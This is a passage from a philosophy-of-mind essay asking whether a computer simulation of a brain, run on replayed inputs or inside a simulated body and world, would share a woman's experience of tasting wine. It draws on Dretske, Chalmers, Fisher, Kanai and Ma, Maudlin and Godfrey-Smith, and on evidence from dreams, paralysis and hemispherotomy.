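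Appealing to evolution avoids that result for a traveller, but not for someone born on the planet. Pautz describes a version in which a species exactly like ours evolved on Inverted Earth, where strange light has always made yellow things send "blue" light to the eye. Harold looks at a blue sky on Earth while Twin Harold looks at a yellow sky on Inverted Earth, and their brains are in the same state. That state has the function of tracking blue in Harold and yellow in his twin, so the tracking theory implies that they have different colour experiences. Dretske accepts that biologically identical creatures with different histories can have different experiences. He says this does not threaten materialism, because being a picture of a particular paper clip is a physical property that depends on more than the state of the paper.

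### The object as part of the experience

Naive realists give objects a more direct part in experience. In *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), John Campbell holds that when you look around a room, your experience consists partly of the things in the room and their layout. M. G. F. Martin defends a similar view. For a naive realist, the woman's tasting consists partly of the wine, so no process in her brain could be the whole experience.

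Pautz thinks this is what anyone would believe before learning about the brain. If you watch a balloon go down, the change you are aware of seems to be in the balloon, not in you. Euclid thought that rays leave the eye and touch the objects we see, and on his theory two people with identical heads could have different experiences because their rays fell on different things. Modern naive realists accept that light travels from objects to the eye. William Fish, for example, thinks that the whole causal process from the object to the brain puts a perceiver in touch with the object.

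The main difficulty is hallucination. Suppose a scientist produces in your brain exactly the activity that seeing a tomato would produce, with no tomato in the room. That activity is enough to make you seem to see a tomato. The same activity occurs when you really see one, so it should cause the same kind of experience then. If that experience already explains how things look to you and why you reach out, the tomato itself seems to add nothing to the explanation.

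In *The Limits of Self-Awareness* (2004), Martin responds by granting that whatever the brain activity produces in the hallucination, it also produces when you see. But he denies that this common element has a feel of its own that could replace the tomato's contribution. He thinks the feel of a perfectly matching hallucination is only that you couldn't tell it from seeing a tomato just by reflecting. That you can't tell them apart can explain why you reach out, but only because seeing a tomato would make you reach out. The explanation of what you do while hallucinating therefore depends on the explanation of what you do while seeing, so the first can't make the second redundant.

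If a replayed-input simulation of the dinner had any experience, that experience would be a perfect hallucination of tasting wine. On Martin's account, it would differ from the woman's experience, although the simulation could never discover this by reflecting. Being unable to tell two experiences apart doesn't prove that they are the same. For example, people often can't tell shade A from shade B, or B from C, yet can easily tell A from C. If A looked exactly like B, and B exactly like C, then A would look exactly like C, so A must look different from B, or B from C.

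It doesn't prove that they differ either. Naive realists think they do because seeing a tomato seems to put us in touch with the tomato itself, but a perfect hallucination seems to do that too. If brain activity can produce this impression of contact without a tomato, the impression is weak evidence that contact with the tomato is part of what seeing it feels like.

### Experience and the past

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson said it couldn't recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone, and that he didn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

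Davidson was writing about thought, but on Dretske's theory his conclusion extends to experience. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so nothing in his brain has the function of tracking anything, and a tomato doesn't look any way to him. Most people find this harder to accept than naive realism. One reason, according to Pautz, is that a naive realist can say your experience now depends only on how the world is now. On Dretske's theory it also depends on the past, so if the whole universe had come into existence ten seconds ago, exactly as it was then, nobody would have experienced red in those ten seconds.

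Pautz doesn't think this settles the matter. His three-year-old daughter can recognise a heart by looking at it, though she knows nothing about evolution. Yet a matching lump of muscle that formed by chance would not be a heart. Similarly, we may know by introspection that we are seeing red without knowing everything that seeing red depends on. This makes the theory less absurd, but it is not evidence that the past matters.

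In *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, Fisher (2007) argues that experience does depend on the objects perceived or on the past. Fisher imagines Pulse World, a planet that orbits a spinning star and receives a burst of radiation a hundred times a second. The bursts would derange a human brain, but the planet's inhabitants evolved with them and can't think properly without them. In the gap between two pulses, everything in the head of Paula, an inhabitant, happens to match everything in the head of Edna, who lives on Earth. Yet Paula is driving along a motorway and enjoying the wind, while Edna is playing the saxophone and worrying that it will squeak.

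A single neuron shows how brains that match could do such different work. Suppose that a neuron fires if

a + b + p ≥ 2,

where a and b are its two inputs, each 0 or 1, and p is 1 during a pulse and otherwise 0. On Earth the neuron fires only if both inputs are active. During a pulse on Pulse World, either input is enough. With billions of such differences, Fisher argues, the same brain could control a saxophonist's fingers in one place and a driver's tentacles in the other.

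Fisher argues that creatures could really think and feel even if their brains needed constant jolts from outside, since our own neurons would behave very differently without a constant supply of oxygen-rich blood. For all we know, our sun sends out some undiscovered pulse that we also need, and learning this wouldn't show that we had never had minds.

Fisher concludes that what is in the head at a given time doesn't determine how things feel at that time, so something else must distinguish Paula from Edna. It could be their present surroundings, as on wide functionalism, or their histories. To choose between these, he imagines surgeons who move both brains into identical vats before the next pulse arrives. Everything in and around the brains is now the same, but he thinks Paula would still be enjoying her drive and Edna would still be nervous. He relies on a principle he calls mental inertia,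 that changes outside a creature's head don't significantly alter the course of its mental states until they change something inside. That leaves only the past to distinguish them. On Fisher's history-oriented functionalism, a mental state depends on the role that brain states like it normally play for that individual, and the individual's history determines what is normal.

The case is less damaging to the brainbound view than Fisher suggests, because the heads match for less than a hundredth of a second. Clark and others grant that an experience takes time, so they can say that a few seconds of matching activity would produce the same experience, but that a hundredth of a second is too short for anyone to enjoy a drive. Fisher could put the pulses further apart, but Paula's brain would then spend longer without the support it needs for driving.

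Mental inertia also supports one of the simulations that history-based views might seem to count against. Suppose someone disconnected the woman's own brain as she raised her glass and fed it the same signals it would have received anyway. Fisher's principle implies that she would go on to taste the wine. (He makes exceptions for a few states, such as thoughts about whatever is in front of you.) Fisher admits he has shown only that we find the principle very natural, not that we must accept it. But anyone who accepts it has a reason to doubt that the present behaviour and surroundings in step 2 of the argument matter to how anything feels.

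### Whether a copy inherits a past

A history-based view leaves open whether a simulation's states have the same jobs as the woman's, because the simulation isn't her own brain. Fisher says there are many questions about which parts of a history matter, and he doesn't discuss copies.

The simulation resembles her because someone scanned her, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by accident. If one of her synapses had been stronger, the simulated one would have been stronger too. Fisher mentions Ruth Millikan's theory as one of this kind, and Millikan explains functions by copying. On her account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because they descend, through reproduction, from hearts that helped their owners survive by pumping it. Scanning may be an unusual way of reproducing a brain, in which case the copy has the original brain's past as well as its wiring.

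But reproduction passes on a function only if the new parts exist because of what the earlier ones did. A scanner copies a tumour as accurately as a healthy cell, and a researcher may want the simulated neurons only as a record of the real ones. Their function would then be to represent the real neurons, as the numbers in a weather model represent the wind, and not to track sourness. Running the simulation for years in a simulated kitchen might not give them that function, because Dretske traces the kind of representation found in experience to a species' evolution, not to what an individual learns.

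If the makers' purpose determines whether a simulation tastes wine, two computers running the same program could differ because one team wanted to study the woman and the other wanted her to survive. A third computer, whose memory had filled with the same program by chance, would taste nothing. A functionalist who finds this unbelievable can take it as a reason to reject history-based views, but someone who already accepts what those views imply about Swampman has less reason to be surprised.

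### True beliefs in a simulated world

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that someone who had always lived in a simulation would not be wrong about everything around them, though the woman's copy may seem to be if it runs in a simulated restaurant. If physicists discovered a level of computation underneath electrons and quarks, we would conclude that tables are made of something surprising, not that there are no tables. We would also still believe in tables if we learned that beings outside our universe had created it, or that our minds were outside physical space and interacted with our bodies from there. Chalmers argues that all three are true for a brain wired for life to a simulated world. When it thinks "there is a table", it is right, because its concept of a table refers to something made of bits, much as the word "water" on Twin Earth refers to XYZ.

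Gaultier (2023) questions one of Chalmers's arguments for this view. He also suggests that if such a brain's everyday beliefs are true for the reasons Chalmers gives, then its beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality are true as well, though Chalmers expects some of those to be false.

The copied brain hasn't always lived in a simulation, and Chalmers discusses two cases that resemble its own. Someone connected to a simulation yesterday may believe they are in Las Vegas when they are in a laboratory. That belief is false because a lifetime in the real world has tied their thoughts to the real Las Vegas, but their beliefs about their childhood are still true. Someone created recently inside a new simulation, complete with memories, has mostly true beliefs about the present but many false ones about the past. The copy is new, like the second person, but its memories come from a real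 life, like the first person's. If the scan ties its thoughts to the original woman's world, it wrongly believes that there is wine in front of it. Otherwise, it may rightly believe that there is simulated wine in front of it, but wrongly believe that it has drunk wine before.

None of this shows that the copy tastes anything. Chalmers assumes from the start that the brain in the vat has experiences like ours, and asks only whether its beliefs are true. He also stays neutral on whether computation is enough for consciousness. What he does provide is an answer to someone who thinks that a simulated world has nothing in it to perceive. If he is right, simulated wine is a real thing inside the computer, and a simulated brain could track it or perhaps even be in contact with it. That helps a closed-loop simulation more than a replayed one, which has no wine of either kind. (The recording did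 begin with real wine, and we can see stars that have since burned out, so one could argue that even the replay has a distant contact with the original glass.)

The table shows which aspects of the woman's sip each set-up preserves. Its entries are based on the assumptions that computation can produce experience, that both closed-loop set-ups deliver the same signals her nerves did, and that contact requires wine to be present at the time.

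| View | Brain-only | Replayed input | Simulated body and world | Robot body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainbound view | None of the three | Feel, and the content a duplicate would share | Feel, shared content, and contact with simulated wine | Feel, content and contact |
| History-based views, if the copy inherits her past | None | Feel and content | Feel, content, and contact with simulated wine | Feel, content and contact |
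| History-based views, if it does not | None | None | Contact with simulated wine only | Contact only |
| Naive realism | None | None, though the simulation could not tell | Contact with simulated wine, and at most a different feel | Feel, content and contact, if sensors can put a simulated brain in touch with the wine's taste |

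## How functionalists can answer

Functionalists who expect a simulation to share the woman's experience can respond to the argument in four ways, each with drawbacks. They can insist that everything relevant to the taste of wine happens in the brain, so a good enough simulation leaves nothing relevant out. They can grant that the body and the world matter, and simulate those too. They can concede that the simulated experience would differ from hers and try to say how much. Or they can hold that only some experiences depend on anything outside the brain.

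### Keeping the role inside the brain

The best-known argument that organisation determines experience is in Chalmers's (1995) *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. According to his principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. To describe a system's functional organisation, we list its components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and inputs, without saying what the components are made of. The description is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that for a brain, the level of neurons is probably enough.

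He means this as a claim about what the laws of nature allow. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons, glia and the like can be conscious, because there may be no other material that can realise the same organisation.

Chalmers argues for the principle by supposing that it is false, and that a silicon robot with exactly his organisation has no experience. Surgeons could then turn him into the robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours just as the neurons did. His experience would have to fade along the way, because vanishing at a single replacement would be a sudden jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature. Chalmers imagines a man partway through the process, whom he calls Joe, watching a basketball game and seeing pale pink where Chalmers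 would have seen bright red. Joe still exclaims about the bright red uniforms and judges that they look bright red, because his speech and judgement work as before. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational person with nothing wrong with him could be so mistaken about his own experience. He concludes that the experience wouldn't fade, and that the robot has it too.

John Searle imagined a different outcome for the same operation. The patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could be the basis for this new horror, because the remaining neurons are working as they always did and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the horror to the chips.

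A second thought experiment deals with experiences that change without fading. If the robot saw blue where Chalmers sees red, replacing some tenth of his brain would have to make a noticeable difference, since nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. Chalmers imagines installing the chips for that tenth alongside the neurons they copy, with a switch between them. Each flip would change how a red apple looks to him, from red to blue or back, but he would notice nothing, even while paying full attention. He thinks this is even less credible than Joe's mistake.

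Neither argument establishes where the organisation ends. Chalmers defines it as a pattern of interaction among components, "and perhaps between these components and external inputs and outputs". He also keeps the brain connected to a working body throughout the replacement. The surgeons replace neurons with chips, but they don't change the body or the things around it, such as the apple and the basketball players. A functionalist who uses wide roles can accept every step, because the replacement preserves both the wide organisation and the narrow one.

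It is tempting to move the switch to the edge of the brain. Suppose that it changes the woman's nerves over from her tongue to a perfectly matching recording. Her brain carries on as before, so if the taste changed she wouldn't notice, which seems as absurd as an apple that changes colour unnoticed. But she wouldn't notice the impulse cartridges in Zuboff's story either. Chalmers doesn't have to accept the cartridges, because he considers only changes that preserve the organisation, and whether a recording preserves it is what wide and narrow functionalists disagree about. (He also admits that no switch can vary a person's past, so his argument doesn't exclude the history-based views. He just thinks it implausible that the distant past could affect experience without leaving a trace in the brain.)

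A narrow functionalist therefore needs a separate reason to draw the boundary at the nerves. One is Chalmers's later proposal that experience requires directly available information. Pelczar offers another in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, at first only for thoughts. On his view, which he calls perimetric functionalism, a person's beliefs and desires depend on the states of the brain's sensory and motor neurons (its input and output surfaces) and on how the outputs depend on the inputs. A brain in a vat keeps these surfaces and its dispositions, and therefore its beliefs, just as a radio's antenna would still be an antenna if there were nothing to receive.

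Pelczar supports this with a case in which surgeons disconnect a sane man's brain and reconnect it to his body in the wrong way, so that his body behaves madly. His brain hasn't changed, so he is surely still sane. This is a problem for the view that a state's role is whatever it would cause in a body, because the same state would cause different behaviour in differently connected bodies. David Lewis answered that only the connections normal in the person's population count. But a brain that formed by chance has no population except itself. If it is also paralysed, Lewis's view implies that it has no beliefs, even when it exactly matches a brain that does. Pelczar avoids both problems by leaving the body out of the definition.

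Pelczar's argument from evolution is less helpful to the narrow view. He says that natural selection favours a brain for how it makes a body behave, and that the brain's inner wiring affects behaviour only through the inputs and outputs at its surface. But motor neurons affect an animal's survival only through what its limbs do, and the limbs affect survival only through what the animal catches or escapes from. Someone could therefore extend Pelczar's reasoning beyond the brain's surface to the outside world.

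Most functionalists, unlike Pelczar, think that mental states depend on everything in a brain's organisation between input and output. The test case is a body with a computer in place of its brain. The computer looks up each incoming pattern of nerve signals in a spreadsheet, sends out the listed response and opens the next spreadsheet. The listed responses make the body behave exactly as you would. Philosophers call the result Blockhead, after Block, who thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. Pelczar accepts that Blockhead has the same beliefs as you, and he extends his view to experience with a version of Chalmers's switch. These conclusions are hard to accept, but a narrow functionalist can exclude the body without them, because requiring the right inner workings as well as the right inputs and outputs still keeps the role inside the brain. Both kinds of narrow functionalist would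 say that a simulation fed the woman's recorded inputs has everything that her experience depends on.

They share a problem. If a definition specifies inputs and outputs as activity in particular human nerves, creatures with different nerves can't share our mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A more abstract definition may include systems that clearly have no minds, such as Block's example of the economy of Bolivia. Pelczar uses an abstract definition that a synthetic replacement for a neuron can satisfy. He admits that if we found a spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, with no clue about the bodies they once controlled, we couldn't say anything definite about what they were thinking. For a narrow functionalist, this is only a limit on what we could find out. Harman would blame the narrow description, because he thought nobody could tell what a thermostat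 is for without knowing about temperatures.

### Adding a body and a world

Kanai and Ma don't think the idea that a mind is partly in the world threatens functionalism. If it is, they say, a simulation has to reproduce an agent together with its body and surroundings. Copying only the brain would therefore be too little, but the objection gives no reason to think a complete copy would fall short.

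Their definitions make it possible to check what a copy leaves out. In the simplest one, two states of a system are equivalent if they lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow:

x ~ y if and only if bₓ(h) = b_y(h) for every h,

where h is a possible sequence of inputs and bₓ(h) is the output the system gives at the end of h if it started in state x. This definition can't tell Blockhead from a person. Kanai and Ma therefore think it is too weak for experience, and they add interventions and readouts inside the system. An intervention sets some part to a chosen value, and a readout records what a part does. On the enriched definition, two states are equivalent only if every permitted intervention, followed by any inputs, has the same effect on every permitted readout. Blockhead now fails, because it has no parts that correspond to the parts of a brain and that someone could reset with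 the right consequences.

A small sum shows how the enriched definition works. Suppose a woman is adding 7, 8 and 6 on paper. She adds 7 and 8, writes 15, looks at what she has written, adds 6 to it and writes 21. Let w be the figure she writes first and r the figure she then reads. If she trusts the page, her brain follows the rule

answer = r + 6.

On real paper, the number she reads (r) is the number she wrote (w), so her answer is w + 6. If a simulation of her brain is fed a recording of the signals she received, it still adds 6 to r, but r is 15 whatever the simulation writes, so its answer is always 21. The two cases give different answers only if someone changes w to a number other than 15.

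| | First figure written (w) | Figure read next (r) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, no slip | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Recording, no slip | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Real paper, slip | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Recording, slip | 16 | 15 | 21 |

After the slip, the simulation gets the right answer and the woman gets the wrong one, so grading only their final answers would favor the simulation.

If we draw the boundary around the brain, the two cases have the same narrow role, because the living brain and the simulated one both add 6 to whatever figure arrives, and resetting any neuron would have the same effects inside both. If we include the paper, their wide roles differ, because changing w changes r in only one case. If she had held the 15 in her memory instead, replacing what she recalled with a recording would have changed even the narrow role. Kanai and Ma's definition gives a definite result for either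 boundary but doesn't specify which one to use.

Kanai and Ma require a copy to include everything that belongs to the original's organisation, but this gives a programmer little help in deciding how much of the world to simulate. The sum seems easy, because the simulation needs a hand, a pencil and a page, and the page only has to store digits. The wine is harder, because nobody knows whether the simulated liquid needs molecules or only a level of acidity. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the level of detail.

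Kanai and Ma's demand that a copy respond correctly to every possible input and intervention could also require simulating far more of the world than anyone would expect. During a three-second sip, the woman could shout. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so an echo could return from a wall some 500 metres away before she had swallowed. The simulation would have to include that wall to respond correctly to everything she might do. Kanai and Ma count only inputs and interventions that belong to the system's own organisation, but the ability to shout and hear the echo surely does. Yet it is hard to believe that her wine would taste different if the wall had been removed without her noticing.

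### Possibilities that never happen

Tim Maudlin raised the general problem in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia. Olympia goes through one particular run of a program and can't do anything else, so by itself it doesn't count as carrying out the program. Maudlin then adds spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. The input never changes, so the spare machinery never moves. Someone who thinks experience depends on what a system would have done on other inputs seems forced to say that attaching the idle machinery could make Olympia conscious, although everything Olympia actually does stays the same.

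The replayed sum can be turned into a case like Olympia. Suppose we leave the recording running but connect a simulated page that takes over as soon as the simulated brain writes anything other than 15. If the brain writes 16, it will then read 16 and answer 22, just as the woman would with real paper. If it writes 15, the page does nothing, and hardly anyone would think that unplugging the page would change what doing the sum was like.

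Kanai and Ma reply that a part belongs to a system's organisation only if it helps to produce what the system actually does. In their toy system with two switches, setting y to a different value would alter everything that followed, but y counts because the system uses its value at every step. By this standard, the page on standby is irrelevant, while the paper in the original sum is relevant because the woman read the 15 from it. The same standard excludes the distant wall and includes the wine. Roughly, then, a simulation would need to include as much of the world as takes part in the episode.

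This reply also lets a wide functionalist describe the difference between real paper and a recording without mentioning unrealised possibilities. The woman reads 15 because she has just written it, whereas the simulation reads 15 because somebody else wrote it earlier, not because of its own command. These causes differ even when no one makes a slip. But the activity in the two brains is the same, so we still need a reason to think that where a signal comes from affects how anything feels. Enactive philosophers faced the same demand when they claimed that two-way coupling matters in its own right.

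The exclusion of idle parts is also hard to reconcile with Kanai and Ma's definition, which covers responses to every permitted input. That includes a wine drinker's response to a fire alarm, though much of the wiring she would use to recognise one is idle while she sips. If that wiring belongs to her organisation, Maudlin can ask why it should affect the taste of the wine. If it doesn't, the definition covers too much. Kanai and Ma might reply that an experience depends only on the parts active during it, and that the full definition describes the whole person. But then a copy that reproduced much less of her could have the experience, and a recording of her inputs begins to seem sufficient.

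A functionalist who says the simulation must also include the body and the world is therefore no longer defending the claim McLean formulated, which was about a simulation of the brain. The new position also implies that a simulation run on replayed inputs may lack an experience, even though the simulated brain does everything the original brain did.

### Accepting a difference

McLean noticed that functionalists can fall back on the claim that the missing loop may matter only a little. This reply is useful only if someone can say how similar the two experiences are.

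Kanai and Ma state a condition under which small differences in organisation lead to small differences in experience. Suppose we can measure both kinds of difference, and that for some fixed number L,

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation.

Under this condition, a copy whose organisation is close enough to the original's can't have a very different experience. Functionalists need a condition like this anyway, since brains are noisy and no two are exactly alike. But they assume it without arguing for it, and nobody knows what L is.

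How we measure organisation also matters. In the sum example, suppose the first figure written could be anything from 11 to 20. Real paper and the recording lead to the same answer for only one of these ten figures, 15, so if we count each figure equally, the difference is 0.9. But if the woman slips only once in a hundred sums, and we weight the figures by how often she would write them, the difference falls to 0.01. If we leave out the paper, it is 0. The formula gives only an upper limit, so even the 0.9 doesn't show that the sum would feel different to the simulation.

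Measuring the experience is no easier. Functionalists often identify an experience by its place among other experiences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The experience of reddish orange, for instance, is partly the one that people judge to be nearer to red than to some other colour. A simulated brain on replayed inputs would make the same comparisons as the woman's brain, at least if comparing is something a brain does, so by this measure its experience doesn't differ from hers. If its experience differs in some other way, the simulation is in Joe's position. It judges that the wine is sharp and sour while tasting something else, and nothing is wrong with its reasoning.

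Chalmers's argument leaves room for a difference too small to notice. There could be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no two neighbouring shades distinguishable. A copy that saw the next shade along wouldn't be badly mistaken about anything. A functionalist could accept a difference that small. It would refute the claim that a faithful simulation has exactly the same experience as the brain, but it would hardly matter to anyone who wanted to run one. However, nobody has explained why cutting the loop through body and world should change an experience so little, if it changes it at all.

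### Letting only some experiences reach outside

In Chalmers's basketball example, he sees red and yellow uniforms and has a headache. A functionalist might say that the headache depends only on his brain, while the look of the uniforms also depends on the uniforms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if colour experiences represent things in the world, a narrow role, which stops at the nerves, may leave out part of what they represent, as it does with beliefs about water. A functionalist who also thinks that this part affects how colours look could define colour experiences by wide roles and headaches by narrow ones. Noë's bet that only some experiences have a purely neural basis would fit this division.

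A simulation of the basketball fan run on replayed inputs would then at least have the headache. It would be conscious, and its makers would owe it whatever they would owe anything else in pain. But the claim that the simulation has exactly the same experience as the brain would still be false, because one missing experience is enough to refute it.

It is hard to sort experiences into inner and outer ones. We can't go by their everyday roles, because even pain's role includes an injury that causes it and a wince that follows, both of which are outside the brain. We also can't go by whether an experience seems to be about something outside the brain, because a toothache seems to be in a tooth. Dreams are another problem, because if someone could dream the taste of wine exactly, the same taste would count as inner when she dreamed it and outer when she drank wine at dinner.

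Experiences may also not be separate things that can be sorted. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, thinks that the basic unit of human experience is the whole of how things feel to someone at a given moment. The focus of her attention, the background, her sense of her body, her mood and her energy all modify one another. A headache makes the crowd sound harsher, and an exciting game can push the headache into the background. If the uniforms' contribution changed, the headache might feel different too. A functionalist can still say that some features of the whole depend on the world and others don't, but could no longer promise that the simulation would keep any of them exactly.

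### Replies from people who reject functionalism

All four answers assume that the right organisation is enough for experience. An objection often associated with Searle is that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain doesn't make anything conscious. Adding a body and a world to the simulation wouldn't help, since they would be simulated too.

Kanai and Ma answer that the word "simulation" covers two things. A climate model simulates a storm because people interpret some of its numbers as pressures and wind speeds. But a system may also have its own organisation, with states that really affect one another and respond to interference in a regular way, regardless of who observes it. In their view, only this organisation matters for experience. They add that simulated water can make a simulated body float, so what water does depends on where we look for its effects.

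This answer helps only if experience is more like addition than like rain. A simulated storm leaves the computer dry, but a simulated woman who adds 7, 8 and 6 to make 21 gets the right answer, and someone could use it to pay a bill. Functionalists think that tasting wine is like adding in this respect. Kanai and Ma don't claim to prove that view. They prove what follows if it is true, and the storm objection alone doesn't show that it is false.

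Kanai and Ma cite Anil Seth for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness may require things that living tissue does, such as metabolism and self-maintenance. They respond by asking what role the biology plays and including that role in what the simulation must copy. This works if metabolism matters because of how it is organised, but not if experience needs living matter as such, because no description of an organisation, however detailed, can supply living matter. Kanai and Ma accept that a digital simulation would then fail to reproduce the experience, but they ask why the material is necessary. The request is reasonable, though functionalists have no proof that the material is unnecessary.

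Kanai and Ma think the strongest objection of this kind comes from integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Supporters of the theory argued in 2024 that a computer could reproduce another system's functions perfectly without sharing its experience, because the computer's parts are connected so differently. Kanai and Ma reply that the computer's circuits may not be the right parts to consider, and that a pattern spread over many circuits might have the necessary structure. They also don't accept the theory's claim that the same system can't be conscious at more than one scale.

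Godfrey-Smith objects to Chalmers's replacement argument by denying that anything made of a different material could be a perfect functional duplicate. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes might fall slightly out of step, and such differences would add up as surgeons replaced more neurons. The person would then behave a little differently, and there would be no reason to assume that experience stayed the same. Block also objects that even if behaviour stayed exactly the same, it would beg the question to infer that experience did. Chalmers answers Godfrey-Smith that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within the range of responses that the neuron itself might have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons' own activity also constantly alters them, so comparing single responses misses how the differences build up.

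This is a good objection to Chalmers's scenario, in which surgeons have to fit real chips among real neurons. It has less force against an atom-by-atom simulation, because a programmer can get every simulated millisecond right however long the computer takes. Godfrey-Smith's positive view applies to both cases. He suspects that experience depends on large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain as well as on signals between cells. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. When they used light to activate a reward circuit, making the smaller object more attractive, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in the flies' brains fell into step with that object's flicker. The result links the rhythm to attention but doesn't show that flies or people need it to feel anything. If they do need it, a computer that only calculated the rhythm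 might not feel anything. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a conscious machine might not have to be alive, but that its hardware would have to work much more like a nervous system than present computers do.

A machine of that kind could still receive only recorded inputs, and so could a living brain. Godfrey-Smith's objection to computers would not apply to the living brain, but a wide functionalist could still doubt that it had the original experience. The same functionalist might accept that an ordinary computer had the experience if it controlled a robot at the dinner table, but Godfrey-Smith would not.

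## Studies of people and animals with the link to body or world cut or altered

Nobody has kept a living brain's activity exactly the same while changing its body and surroundings. But sleep, drugs, injury and surgery can weaken a person's contact with the world, and researchers can stimulate a brain directly or change what happens when an animal moves. These cases help show whether a kind of experience needs a particular connection to the body or world. They can't show what a brain would experience without any body, because every brain studied developed in a body and was still in one at the time.

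### Dreams and paralysis

People can dream of drinking wine while their mouths are empty and their arms lie still. They dream in non-REM sleep as well as in REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, cite two studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. In one study, the sleepers described a dream after 45 per cent of awakenings, thought they had been dreaming but couldn't say what about after 33 per cent, and reported no experience after 22 per cent. In the other, the figures were 34, 39 and 28 per cent. Sleepers who reported no experience may have had one and forgotten it.

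So a brain can have experiences with very little sensory input and without being able to affect the things it seems to see. Dreaming is probably the closest natural counterpart to a brain-only simulation. But a sleeping brain still receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut and helps control those organs, which a brain-only simulation would not do. Thompson and Cosmelli count dreaming as one of the ways a living body regulates itself, so they don't regard dreamers as exceptions to their view. A dream of wine also draws on memories of waking life, and nobody has shown that it tastes exactly like a real sip.

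Paralysis removes movement but leaves the senses working. By 1947 doctors had begun to use curare, a drug that stops nerve signals from making muscles contract, and some thought it might also make patients unconscious. That year the anaesthetist Scott Smith tested this on himself. His colleagues gave him enough curare to paralyse him completely and pumped air into his lungs. Afterwards he reported that he had been awake throughout, and he could describe what they had said and done.

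Smith's report is strong evidence against the view that people have experiences only while they are moving. He was like a replayed-input simulation in that his brain's commands could change almost nothing he saw or heard. But he knew that his body wasn't responding. In a replay of the dinner, the simulated brain would send the command to lift the glass and then receive the sensations of lifting it. We can't tell from Smith's case whether an experience of successful action would stay the same if the action had no effect.

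Locked-in syndrome can leave people almost as immobile as Smith for years. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem that cuts the pathways carrying commands to the face and limbs. Most patients can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements to spell out words. They can therefore describe their experiences as they have them, which Smith couldn't do once the drug had fully taken effect. Their eye movements also give them some control over what they see. They had moved normally for years before the stroke, so their cases don't show whether someone who had never moved could have experiences like theirs.

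### Phantom limbs and cells outside the brain

Many people who have lost an arm or a leg still feel it, often painfully, so their feeling of the limb can't depend on still having it. Prinz cites phantom pain to support his claim that no known cells outside the brain vary with experience in the way the basis of experience should.

A phantom limb is weaker evidence about the rest of the body. A person with a phantom arm still has a heart, a gut and the other arm, and injured nerves in the stump may keep sending signals. In most cases, the brain also had a real arm to learn from.

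Thompson and Cosmelli object that Prinz relies on studies of people who are already conscious. They look instead to studies that compare being awake with being in a coma or under anaesthetic, to find out what makes someone conscious at all. The results point to the thalamus and the brainstem, regions beneath the cortex. The brainstem also helps to control breathing, heartbeat and other bodily processes, and Thompson and Cosmelli argue that such regions are so closely connected to the body that we can't separate their contribution to consciousness from the body's.

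Their reply shows that Prinz's requirement is too narrow, because a part of the body could be necessary for consciousness as a whole without varying with each sight or taste. But the thalamus and brainstem are parts of the brain, and their close connections with the body don't make the body part of what consciousness consists of. Showing that the body is part of it would require a case in which consciousness disappeared even though those regions kept working normally without a body.

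Clark agrees with Prinz's conclusion but points out that correlations between brain activity and experience don't establish it either. He describes a 2007 experiment in which Schyns and colleagues used electrical recordings from the scalp to track, step by step, how the brain processes each interpretation of an ambiguous picture, which can look like either some nuns or the head of Voltaire. But the picture was in front of the viewers the whole time, and their eyes were free to move over it. We can't tell from the recordings whether the picture and the eye movements only drove the brain activity or were part of what made up the experience.

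### Cortex cut off inside the skull

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting the diseased half of the cortex from everything else. In this operation, called a hemispherotomy, they cut its connections with the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The seizures can then no longer spread. The patient remains conscious and can talk about what they see and feel, but only by means of the hemisphere that is still connected. Nobody can ask the isolated half anything. (In some patients it still receives signals about smells.)

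Some researchers have suggested that it might be an "island of awareness", with experiences of its own such as dreams. They have looked for evidence in two kinds of brain recording, whose results seem at first to conflict.

Colombo and colleagues describe a study of two children, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020). Brain scans showed that the isolated hemisphere was still organised, with networks of regions active together despite reduced blood flow. A computer program that sorted patients by their scans matched this pattern to the minimally conscious state, in which patients show only slight signs of awareness.

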